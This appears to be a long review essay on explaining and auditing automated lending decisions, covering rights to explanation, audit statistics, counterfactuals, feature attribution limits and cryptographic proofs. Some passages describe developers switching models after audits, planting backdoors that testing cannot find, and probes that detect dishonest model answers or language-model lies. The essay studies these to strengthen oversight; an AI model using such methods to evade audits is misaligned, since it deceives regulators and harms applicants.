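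Taylor sees several obstacles to giving people such reasons. It may be impossible to establish reliably which factors affected a complex system's decision. A model also has no reasons of its own, and she compares asking for them to asking a cloud why it rained. The company has reasons but often keeps them secret. A right to all this information would also subject institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced. Requiring only that an explanation exist in principle would not help, because the aim was to give real people something they could use.

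The point about clouds seems the weakest of these. The applicant can ask why the lender chose to rely on loan history, and the lender can have reasons. The lender's choice to keep them secret doesn't prove that reasons are unavailable. Taylor partly accepts this, since she says people could reasonably ask a secretive company for its reasons if it became more open.

She recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes when their reasons are unavailable. If a system consistently favours the rich or reduces social mobility, people can object to it without knowing why it does so. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's view that misogyny is about what women face rather than what misogynists think.

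On this approach, the lender should send the applicant something like the audit report, but with more information. A good report might show whether the model keeps poorer people from ever building a loan history, a social harm that no letter about one application could reveal. But it would do less than such a letter for the applicant's autonomy. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve the purposes of explanations, and that a developed proposal would have to show how outcomes could promote fairness and protect autonomy.

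That is a large gap, because one of her own examples is an applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again. Outcome figures might help a little. If the lender published approval rates by length of loan history, the applicant might learn that it approves people with five years of history twice as often as people with one. But if something else about those people explains the difference, she could spend four years building a longer history without improving her chances.

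In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases. They consider the most popular versions of this right, including a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision and a right to a high-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get the benefits people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar areas of social and natural science policy. They concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but argue that such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

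How much rarity matters depends partly on how much work it takes to explain a decision. Suppose that one refusal in 1,000 is a mistake that only an explanation would reveal. A lender that refuses 50,000 people a year would have to explain all 50,000 refusals to help 50 people. This might be worthwhile if each explanation were a short automatic letter, but not if each took a loan officer a day. The real rate of such mistakes would also be hard to measure without first explaining a large sample of decisions.

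Rarity is also a weaker objection to Vredenburgh's argument than to an argument only about mistakes, because every refused applicant, even one the lender was right to refuse, has an interest in planning and in influencing the rules. To answer this, Karlan and Kugelberg need their other claim, that there are better ways to secure those benefits.

### Justifying the rule

The applicant's third letter contained the lender's justification for counting loan history. Some philosophers think decision-makers owe people this kind of justification, even if nobody can say how the model works.

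In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which make the action right. For example, a loan officer might refuse a man a loan because she dislikes him, when he also couldn't afford it. Her dislike is the motivating reason, and his inability to pay is a normative reason.

Babic and colleagues argue that a good explanation should supply motivating reasons, and that post-hoc tools such as LIME cannot do this. An applicant called Steve might learn from LIME's simplified formula that he would have received a loan if his income had been higher. The tool would produce a formula with different weights for another applicant, Stacey, because a straight line that touches a curve at one point can't follow it everywhere. They regard Steve's explanation as a rationalisation of the decision to refuse him.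 If the lender used such a tool to write the statement about loan history, the applicant could spend years acting on a rationalisation.

A justification doesn't require reconstructing the model's calculation. Babic and colleagues compare it to an appeal in an American federal court. The appeal judge checks for legal errors and asks whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover what really motivated the trial judge. They think an algorithm is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms.

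They also agree with London that people can trust a medicine without understanding it, if they trust the trials and the institutions behind it. Understanding a system can also make people trust it less. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent system for allocating donated organs that uses only legitimate factors, except that it slightly reduces a patient's chances if she drives a red sports car.

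They are right that trust doesn't require understanding. But the patients who learn about the sports-car rule are better off, because they stop trusting a system that doesn't deserve their trust. If the hospital had justified only the legitimate factors, they would have kept trusting the system.

The same problem affects the mortgage. A justification for a rule is worth little to the applicant if the model follows a different rule, or if the facts behind the justification are wrong. Suppose that the lender writes that it counts loan history because people who have repaid loans for years are responsible borrowers. Its records cover 2,000 past borrowers, half with long histories and half with short ones:

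| | Well-off borrowers | Other borrowers | Total defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long loan history | 800, of whom 16 default (2%) | 200, of whom 14 default (7%) | 30 in 1,000 |
| Short loan history | 200, of whom 4 default (2%) | 800, of whom 56 default (7%) | 60 in 1,000 |

In these records, loan history predicts default only as a sign of wealth, which is the possibility that worried Taylor. People with short histories default twice as often, so the lender's justification looks sound, but among borrowers of similar wealth, loan history makes no difference.

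An expert who opened the model could see that a short history lowered the applicant's score, but could not find the fault from the model alone, because it depends on a fact about borrowers. An auditor with the lender's records could find it by making the comparison in the table, but would need the lender's justification, or a good guess at it, to know that the comparison was worth making. So for this fault, a justification and an audit together are more useful than access to the model.

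The justification also lets the applicant dispute the lender's reasoning. She can reply that paying rent on time for twelve years is as good a sign of responsibility as repaying a loan. If the comparison shows that loan history merely tracks wealth, she can object that the lender is penalising her for not being rich. But the justification doesn't help her discover that the credit bureau lost the record of her car loan, or whether the lender accepted other people with histories as short as hers.

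Pamuk wants governments to give their justifications to the public. She thinks people may never intuitively understand how a model's inputs relate to its outputs, however much technical detail they receive. Officials should therefore defend the choices people made around the model, such as what it optimises and how they trained it, as well as its effects on different groups. She calls this a system-level justification. Vredenburgh's proposal instead gives a right to each individual.

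Her example is the algorithm that the UK government used to predict A-level grades in 2020. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel the exams, which many students take at the end of school. The algorithm relied partly on each school's past results. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the largest reductions. An official could have told one of these students that a higher ranking within her school would have improved her grade. This explanation would not have helped her, since it was too late to change her ranking, and it would have hidden the pattern across schools.

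Pamuk thinks the government's account of its choices was more useful. The government had wanted to limit grade inflation and preserve the average distribution of past grades, and the public could connect these aims with the harm to state schools. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. Pamuk says the algorithm broke no law, so a legal audit might have found nothing wrong.

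The A-level algorithm did not use machine learning, which probably made it easier to trace the results to the government's choices. Pamuk's argument also relies on the idea that governments act in their citizens' name. A private lender does not, and its applicants can't vote it out, though a regulator could require it to publish a similar justification.

### Who gets the blame

Explanations can also direct blame away from the people who made the important choices. When the lender writes that the applicant's loan history was too short, the letter describes her shortcoming but omits that somebody at the lender decided to count loan history. Pamuk argues that telling a person what she should change places responsibility for the result on her. It also gives the decision-maker more power over how she lives, since she has little choice but to follow the advice if the outcome matters enough to her.

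Pamuk applies this to "Catch and Revoke", a policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. Under the policy, the government used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and revoked the visas of students whose posts fitted the description. If the government told a student which phrases led it to revoke her visa, other students could keep their visas by avoiding those phrases, but they would speak less freely. Officials could give this explanation without defending the definition of support for terrorism or saying how many mistaken revocations the government was willing to accept.

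A decision-maker who simply relied on a system may also pass responsibility on to it, as Buijsman notes. A post-hoc explanation could make this easier. If the lender announces that the model gave too much weight to loan history, it may sound as though the lender merely discovered the model's mistake. Pamuk similarly thinks that technical explanations in general draw attention away from the people who choose a system's goals and decide which errors to tolerate.

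This is a reason to be careful about what the explanation includes, but not a good reason for the lender to stay silent, because silence would protect it even better. The lender could write that it chose to count loan history, name the manager who approved that choice and give the reasons for it. The applicant would then know whom to question, even if nobody could tell her exactly how the model produced her score.

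## Mathematical results: what can be established without seeing the reasons

An applicant who knows whom to question still needs evidence, and without the lender's help she may be able to get only a set of decisions. We can use statistics to measure fairly exactly how much those decisions prove.

Suppose that five of the ten matched applications from the mortgage lawsuit came from white applicants and five from black applicants, and that the algorithm accepted all five white applicants and none of the black applicants. There are 252 ways to choose five people out of ten, so if the choice had nothing to do with race, the chance of this split would be 1 in 252, or about 0.4%.

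That figure is right only if the testers chose the ten applications before seeing any results. Suppose someone tried 100 such sets on an algorithm that ignored race and accepted five people each time. They would have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one set that split this way.

### How many decisions are enough

Most unfair systems don't accept everyone in one group and refuse everyone in another. Suppose that in an auditor's sample, a lender approved 70% of white applicants and 60% of black applicants. The gap is 10 percentage points, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. With n people in each group, the 95% margin of error for the gap is roughly 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/n + 0.6 × 0.4/n).

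| People in each group | Margin of error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 points | −3 to 23 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 6 to 14 points |
| 10,000 | 1.3 points | 8.7 to 11.3 points |

The lender can plausibly reply that there is no gap if each group has 100 people, but not if each has 1,000. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, which is easy if the auditor can send applications to the model automatically but difficult if each one has to go through a branch. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) notes that in practice auditors have a limited number of queries, which they would agree on with the company beforehand.

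Detecting rare faults takes larger samples. Suppose the auditor resubmits loan applications with only the applicant's race changed, and counts each changed decision as a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean tests the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean tests. At that failure rate, a lender that decides 500,000 applications a year would treat about 50 people differently because of their race.

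A low overall failure rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. If 1% of applicants are recent immigrants, a random sample of 30,000 will include about 300 of them. Even if the system fails on none of them, its failure rate for recent immigrants could still be 1 in 100. An auditor should test more people from any group where she suspects a problem, but she may not think of every group.

An auditor can prove that a lender's system has a fault more easily than the lender can prove that it has none. One application whose outcome changes with the applicant's race is enough to show that the fault exists, but no number of clean tests can rule it out. Clean tests can support the lender's weaker claim that faults are rare, but only for applications like those in the sample.

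### Getting reasons from queries

Queries can also produce reasons of a kind. Suppose a lender approves an application if 0.4 times the applicant's income in thousands of pounds, plus 2 times her years of credit history, is at least 40. An applicant who earns £60,000 and has six years of credit history scores 24 + 12 = 36, so the lender refuses her.

A tester who has never seen the formula could resubmit her application with a higher income. The model approves her at £80,000, refuses her at £65,000 and approves her at £70,000, and a few more attempts show that £70,000 is the lowest income that works. The tester then returns her income to £60,000, lengthens her credit history instead, and finds that eight years is enough. So she would have got the loan with £10,000 more income or two more years of credit history.

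Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that companies should give people counterfactual explanations. Such an explanation states that a model returned a certain score because some variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had different values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan if her income had been £45,000.

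"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" argues that explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it and find out what to change next time, and that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. Such an account might involve millions of variables, so a lay person could hardly use it, and the company may want to keep it secret.

There is often more than one counterfactual. The applicant could also get the loan with £5,000 more and one more year. Wachter and colleagues think reporting several may be more helpful than reporting only the smallest change, because some things are easier to change than others. But whoever chooses which to report can leave out an embarrassing one. If moving to another postcode would also have reversed the decision, a lender could truthfully tell the applicant about her income and not mention the postcode.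 An outside tester could discover the postcode's effect by changing it.

Even when the lender reports them honestly, counterfactuals describe only how the decision depends on facts about the applicant. They don't show how the model calculates the decision, why the lender built it that way, or whether the dependence makes sense. Wachter and colleagues imagine someone who thinks being a Capricorn makes a person more trustworthy. This person could correctly tell a Gemini that he would have trusted her if she had been a Capricorn, but star signs would still have nothing to do with trustworthiness.

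The condition that everything else stays the same can also fail in practice. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £10,000 more may lose points for being new in the job, if the model takes time in a job as an input. The advice also applies only to the current model. If the lender retrains it next year, her two extra years of history may no longer be enough. So counterfactuals give her something to act on, but they don't give her the justification that some philosophers think she is owed.

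Queries can reveal almost everything about a simple enough rule. The tester has found that £10,000 of income makes up for two years of history, so one year is worth £5,000. She needs only one fact about the inside of the system, which is that the lender uses a weighted sum of income and history. She can then work out that it approves anyone whose income in thousands plus five times their years of history reaches 100. This is the lender's formula multiplied by 2.5, so it gives the same decision in every case.

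### When the lender can change the model

All of this evidence describes the model that answered the queries, but the lender may use a different one the next day. Companies have cheated on tests before. Kroll, Huey and colleagues note in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that Volkswagen designed engine software to defeat emissions tests.

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) studied a company that changes its model after an audit but keeps every answer it gave the auditor. Suppose a lender has 2,000 equally common kinds of applicant in one group. An auditor picks 1,000 of them at random and finds that the lender approves 600, so she correctly estimates an approval rate of about 60%. The lender then switches to a model that gives the same answers for those 1,000 kinds and refuses the rest. The approval rate falls to 30%, but the auditor would get the same answers if she repeated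 her queries. If the new model approved the rest instead, the rate would rise to 80%.

Yan and Zhang's solution is to choose queries whose answers restrict what the lender can do later. The auditor has to know what family of models the lender's model belongs to, such as weighted sums of certain facts. She then proceeds as follows:

1. She lists every model in the family that fits the answers so far, and works out the gap in approval rates between the two groups under each.
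2. If the largest and smallest gaps are far apart, she sends the query that will leave her with the fewest further queries to make in the worst case.
3. She stops when the largest and smallest gaps differ by no more than twice the error she is willing to accept, and reports the midpoint.

If the remaining models all have gaps between 8 and 12 points, for example, she can report 10 points and be wrong by at most 2, whichever model the lender uses. Yan and Zhang prove that no method without random choices can guarantee this with fewer queries in the worst case. The calculation is impractical for large families, so they also design a randomised method that is easier to compute and needs only moderately more queries.

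An auditor who chooses queries well may need far fewer of them. With random sampling, halving the error takes four times as many queries. For some families of weighted sums, an auditor can instead choose queries that closely approximate the model itself, and then halving the error adds only a fixed number of queries. The tester in the previous example did something similar, because once she has found the threshold in two places, the lender can't switch to a very different weighted sum without changing an answer it gave her.

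This advantage disappears if the lender's family of models is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, as in the example with 2,000 kinds of applicant. Then only the cases the auditor has already tested are safe. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that any auditor who compares several groups needs a minimum number of queries, however well she chooses them, and that this number depends partly on how varied the possible models are. A lender that restricts itself to a simpler family is therefore easier to audit, even if it never reveals which model it uses.

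Auditors have other defences. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes work by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, who showed that an auditor who already knows something about the correct answers can detect manipulation if the company doesn't know exactly what she knows. A regulator could also sample the lender's real decisions without warning, which would make a switch after the audit much less useful.

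Random sampling doesn't help against a fault that someone has hidden. The twenty-field loan form allows 10<sup>20</sup> different applications. Suppose an employee makes the model approve one exact combination of entries, whatever the applicant's finances, and sells the combination to fraudsters. A tester who sent a million applications a second would need about three million years to try them all. Goldwasser and co-authors have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant faults that no feasible amount of testing will find.

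A fault of that kind matters more for fraud and sabotage than for ordinary discrimination. If a lender's model treats thousands of black applicants worse, their applications are common enough to turn up in a sample. If testers will almost never meet a fault by accident, ordinary applicants will almost never meet it either, unless somebody knows how to trigger it.

### Can a summary of the model replace more queries?

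The lender might offer the auditor a list of how much each fact contributed to an applicant's score. Such lists are produced by feature attribution methods, two widely used examples of which are SHAP and Integrated Gradients. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these two methods can do no better than guessing on some of the questions people most want to answer, such as whether a higher income would help the applicant.

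The theorem covers any method with two sensible-sounding properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of some comparison group. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate contributions from each fact, the number for income depends only on income's contribution. Completeness makes the numbers depend on people who may be very different from the applicant.

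Suppose a model uses only income. Half of the comparison group earns £20,000 and half earns £100,000, and the applicant earns £60,000. Here are two models she might be facing, with scores in between lying on straight lines:

| Income | Score under model A | Score under model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 10 | 70 |
| £60,000 (the applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| £100,000 | 70 | 10 |

Under both models, the comparison group's average score is 40 and the applicant's score is 50. A complete method must therefore report that her income contributed +10 in both cases. Earning more would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B. She can't tell from the +10 which model is in use, but she can find out with a single query if she gets to see the score, because at an income of £65,000 model A gives 52.5 and model B gives 45.

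Bilodeau and colleagues show that examples like this exist for every applicant and every pair of local patterns if the family of possible models is moderately rich, as ordinary neural networks are. Suppose an auditor's way of reading the numbers gives her at least an 80% chance of flagging any model that relies on a forbidden fact. Then she also has at least an 80% chance of flagging some models that don't rely on it near this applicant. She could do as well by ignoring the numbers and flagging 80% of models at random.

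This is a worst-case result, so attribution methods might work better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attributions showed in which direction to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data such as credit records, but failed in many other cases. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

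To grade the explanation methods, the researchers needed correct answers to compare them with. They got these by making 20 copies of each example, changing one feature slightly in each copy, and looking at the outputs. An auditor with black-box access could often run the same kind of queries and skip the explanation.

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many queries an auditor needs, assuming a limit on how quickly the model's output can change. Suppose an auditor wants at least a 90% chance of noticing that a 5% change in the input can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries are enough if only one feature changes. If the effect may depend on ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the auditor needs roughly 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with more features. Direct testing is therefore practical for a few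 suspicious facts on a loan form, but not for every possible combination of them.

Some explanations are useful despite the theorem. If the model is a weighted sum, most attribution methods describe it correctly. Gradients reliably describe how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. But an auditor often won't know whether either case applies unless she knows what kind of model she is auditing.

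*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are closely correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and rent carry nearly the same information. Of two equally accurate models trained on the same data, one may rely on income and the other on rent. If the lender replaces one model with the other, a faithful ranking will change, and a stable ranking will be wrong about at least one of them. The lender could avoid both problems by not ranking income against rent, but then the ranking would be incomplete. So an applicant might receive a different main reason after the lender retrains its model, even though hardly any decisions have changed.

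### When should a regulator insist on a simple model?

If summaries of complex models are this unreliable, a regulator might ban complex models. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse this choice with an economic model. In it, a lender and a regulator both want accurate predictions of who will repay, but the regulator also cares about something else, such as the difference between average scores for minority and other borrowers. She can't fully understand a complex model.

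The regulator can either require a model simple enough for her to read and control completely, or let the lender use a complex model and audit a summary of it. In this version of an audit, she chooses a few variables, calculates how the model's scores vary with them on average, requires these averages to match her targets, and leaves everything else to the lender.

With a simple model, she loses whatever accuracy only a complex model could provide, and with an audit, she loses control over any part of the disagreement that the summary misses. Blattner and colleagues give the example of a company that audits how a hiring manager's algorithm treats college degrees. The algorithm can still mark people down for employment gaps, which may put women at a disadvantage if they have more of them.

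From this they derive that the regulator should require simple models only if a few variables describe her ideal model better than they describe her disagreement with the lender. If her ideal model is simple and the lender's aims differ from hers in complicated ways, she should restrict the lender to simple models. If good predictions require a complex model but the disagreement is easy to locate, she should allow complex models and audit them.

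The condition also affects what she should audit. Blattner and colleagues show that the regulator does better with variables that capture the disagreement than with those that best summarise the model's overall behaviour, which many explanation tools pick. If she worries about racial gaps, she should look at how the model treats the facts that differ most between groups, even if those facts have little influence on most scores.

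The test used about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and 518 variables. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables, and the audits also used five. The lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

| Model | Approval gap between majority and minority | Prediction error (mean squared) |
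|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.55 points | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 points | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 points | 0.1142 |
| Complex, audited on the best general summary | 0.87 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, audited on group differences | 0.04 points | 0.1031 |

Both audited models had smaller gaps and made better predictions than either simple model. The audit aimed at group differences almost closed the gap, and the resulting model was only slightly less accurate than the one under the general audit. In a second exercise, the regulator cared about how well the model would predict defaults in a recession, and the audited complex models again met her goal better than the simple ones.

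These results are good evidence that a regulator doesn't need to understand a whole model to control one known problem. They are weaker evidence against simple models in general, because five variables out of 518 is a severe limit, and a readable model with twenty might have lost much less accuracy. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the relevant data as well as the lender does, that the scores she audits are the real ones, and that she knows what she and the lender disagree about. An audit focused on race might not reveal that the model treated disabled applicants badly.

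Blattner and colleagues also consider fining lenders after bad results. This avoids the need for summaries, but results arrive late, and a regulator who sees many defaults can't easily tell whether the cause was a bad model or bad luck. Lenders that fear fines for bad luck may become too cautious. The researchers therefore think the best policy would combine fines with checks on the model before use.

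The regulator's aims in this analysis include accuracy and the gap between groups, but not an applicant's interest in knowing why the lender refused her. If she is owed a reason, a simple model has an advantage that the table does not show.

### Proving which rule the lender used

Most of the methods so far depend on the lender using the same model it tested. Kroll and colleagues have a way to check this without making the model public. They want organisations to be able to prove that they decided every case under rules fixed in advance and applied consistently. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity. Publishing the source code would not prove it, since a person audited by the tax authority could still wonder whether the published rule selected her or an official picked her on a whim.

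The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The lender takes the file containing its rule, adds a long random number as a key, and runs both through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters. It then publishes the string, perhaps in a newspaper. Nobody can feasibly work out the rule from the string. The lender also can't feasibly find another rule and key that produce the same string, so if it later changes the rule's threshold from 40 to 41, the file will no longer match. A court can order the lender to hand over the file and the key, then check that they produce the published string. If the lender refuses or has lost the key, Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could assume the worst about the contents.

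A commitment proves that the rule existed on a certain date, but not that the lender used it. Kroll and colleagues add a zero-knowledge proof to show that, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A standard illustration uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. A colour-blind tester doubts that they differ. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. Someone who sees the colours will always be right, while someone who is bluffing will be right half the time and would get 20 answers in a row right only about once in a million attempts. The tester becomes convinced that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which one is red.

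The lender would use the same principle with more complicated mathematics. It would publish separate commitments to its rule, the applicant's data and its decision, then prove that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision. The woman with a score of 36 could verify that the lender refused her under the same rule as everyone else, without learning the rule or anybody else's data. The lender could also prove certain facts about the rule, for instance that her score would have been the same if she had been a man. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) developed similar protocols in economic theory, including one in which the organisation never fully reveals its rule.

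The proof shows the applicant that the lender used the committed rule, but not what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation provides that information, but she has to trust that it describes the rule the lender really used.

Researchers have since built systems that prove more than a single decision. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a company first commits to its training data and model, and proves that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can then request calculations on the data or the model, such as an error rate for each group, and receive the results with proofs that they are correct. Confidential-PROFITT lets a company prove that it trained a decision tree under fairness constraints. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides proofs of training for XGBoost, the boosted-tree program that Blattner and colleagues used for their complex credit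 model.

The amount of computation required has been the main obstacle, particularly for proofs about training, which involves far more calculation than a single prediction. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarized one system for proving training that did not yet work beyond logistic regression, a simple method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. This would be a severe limit for a chatbot, but less so for a lender that already uses logistic regression.

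*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports much lower computing requirements for language models, which are far larger than a typical credit model. Each proof took 41 to 59 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. It was about 17 to 20 mebibytes, the size of several photographs. Some earlier systems, including ZkAudit, have to prove every training step separately, and *zkLLMPoT* certifies a much larger model in less time than they need for one step of a small one. The benchmarks used synthetic numbers as inputs, so they measure the time and data needed for the cryptography, not for a real audit. If the figures hold up in practice, a lender with a small model could hardly refuse to provide such proofs on grounds of cost.

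The company could still refuse for other reasons, because these methods require its cooperation, whereas anyone can submit the ten matched applications. The methods are therefore more useful to a regulator that can make proofs a condition of a licence than to a journalist or a rejected applicant.

Even a cooperative lender has to prove that the certified model is the one it uses on customers. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) addresses this by having the company commit to every query it receives and every answer it gives. The company then proves that the gap between groups in these records is below a public threshold. But a company could invent records of fair decisions or leave out unfair ones, so the protocol also needs checks that the records match what customers received.

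A valid proof also depends on the data behind it. Under the definition in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a company proves that its model has some property, such as accuracy or fairness, on a given test dataset. A proof that a model matches arrest records, for example, wouldn't show that it predicts crime. Similarly, if the credit bureau has lost the record of an applicant's car loan, the lender can still prove that it applied its rule correctly to her incorrect file.

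The proof also does not show that the rule is good. Kroll and colleagues state that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy, and that deciding whether a rule is well justified is a separate task. A lender could commit to a rule that takes ten points off everyone who has ever lived in a poor district, apply it identically to every applicant and prove that it had done so each time. The proofs would protect applicants from a loan officer who wanted to make exceptions for his friends. To object to the rule itself, applicants would need someone to test its effects or a court to order it disclosed.

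## Controlled experiments: does looking inside help to find faults?

An auditor who wants to test the effects of a lender's rule has to decide how much access to the lender's model to ask for. Cen and Alur argue that she needs at least black-box access, which lets her submit applications of her choice and see the answers. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit also requires access to the model's parameters and the records of how the lender built it.

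Much of Cen and Alur's case is practical. An auditor can use one set of test applications on every lender, and she doesn't have to rewrite it when a lender replaces a decision tree with a neural network. She can run the test before launch, she needs less technical skill, and the lender keeps its trade secrets. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues go further and say that black-box access is more than enough in many cases. They even suggest that limiting queries might be appropriate, because an auditor who made enough of them could in theory reconstruct the model.

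Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor with the parameters can search for faults much more efficiently. Suppose a model uses 500 facts about each applicant, and the auditor wants to know which facts affect a score most. If she sees only outputs, she has to change the facts one at a time, which takes about 500 queries. If she has the parameters of a neural network, a single calculation gives her the gradient, which shows how the score responds to a tiny change in each fact. She can then use the gradient to look for applications that the model handles badly, instead of relying on chance to find them. This advantage is greatest for image classifiers and other neural networks. The boosted trees in Blattner and colleagues' credit model have no useful gradient, since their scores change in jumps.

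The parameters can also help to show that a fault is absent, which queries alone can't do without further assumptions. For example, if a formula doesn't include address, anyone who reads it can tell that changing the address can't change the answer. Casper and colleagues admit that nobody can yet analyse large networks this thoroughly. They also think deeper access helps with repairs. A developer who knows only which cases went wrong can do little except train the model on more cases like them, which may leave the cause in place.

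Companies object that deeper access would expose their secrets. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. They point out that auditors could run their analyses on the company's own servers or premises without copying the parameters, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

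Cen and Alur concede that a black-box audit can't show whether the developers followed good practice, and that it may not give someone enough evidence to go to court. To decide how much more access an auditor should have, they suggest treating the audit as a statistical test with a legal presumption. Suppose a small sample puts a lender's approval gap between −3 and 23 percentage points. If the law presumes that the lender is fair, the lender passes, because the gap could be zero. If the lender has to prove that the gap is below 5 points, it fails on the same evidence. Whoever has the burden of proof needs enough access to collect the missing evidence. In this case, that means data on more decisions, and access to the model's parameters wouldn't help much.

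### How much does deeper access add?

Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, measured how much an audit improves with deeper access to the model. They trained a small neural network, which they call a probe, to do the audit. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of the audited model it had access to. That access ranged from the prediction alone to the raw score and the hidden layers, which hold the intermediate steps of the model's calculation.

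One task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap. A probe can learn to do this only from models with known gaps, so the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. Each classifier used five facts about a person, including the person's group. To produce a wide range of gaps, the researchers rewarded unequal predictions in some classifiers during training and penalised them in others. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested it on 253 others, using between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

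With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error in the estimated fairness gap by 4 to 10 percentage points. Making the probe larger reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access by only 1 to 3. This is to be expected, because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The outputs therefore contain everything the auditor needs, and her main problem is having too few of them. Still, an improvement of 2 or 3 points could matter to a regulator who tolerates a gap of only 5.

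Another task was to catch a developer who answers a query dishonestly by returning the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers for this task, and the probe judged one answer at a time. They measured its success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

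When the probe received only yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A "yes" looks the same whichever application it belongs to. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Goyal and colleagues think the layer nearest the input may retain information about the application that later layers lose. More queries also helped, up to about 100 per model, but mainly when the probe received more than the prediction.

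These gains bring the average score to about 0.69, so even with full access the probe would put nearly a third of such pairs in the wrong order. That average includes probes with very few queries, and better-equipped ones scored higher. Still, a regulator who suspected a lender of lying would probably want other evidence before accusing it. Without seeing inside the model, she could compare the lender's answers with the decisions its real customers received, or demand cryptographic proofs that each answer came from the model the lender had committed to.

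On these results, Cen and Alur's minimum is nearly sufficient for measuring an approval gap, and Casper and colleagues are right that it fails against a developer who cheats. An auditor who can't get the parameters can often make up for it with more queries if she is measuring a gap. She can't make the same trade if she suspects dishonest answers and sees only "yes" or "no". (In a third task, on detecting lies by language models, most of the benefit came with the first hidden layer the probe could see.)

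It is uncertain how far this carries over to a real lender. The data were synthetic, and the classifiers used five facts, while the credit model that Blattner and colleagues studied used 518. The probe had been trained on more than a thousand similar models with known gaps, and no regulator has such a collection. The charts that compare combinations of access, queries and probe size show the best of 64 runs for each combination, but a real auditor gets one run and can't tell whether it was lucky. However, Goyal and colleagues note that a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same resources.

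The bigger limitation, for anyone interested in explanations, is that the probe never receives any. It takes in hidden values and produces a number. If a lender were refusing applicants because of their address, the probe might estimate the resulting gap very well without showing anyone that address was the cause. To find out whether explanations help people find faults, researchers have to give people explanations.

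### What people do with explanations

Suppose a hospital asks an engineer to check a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a tag that a hospital has put on some of the images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would help her notice this.

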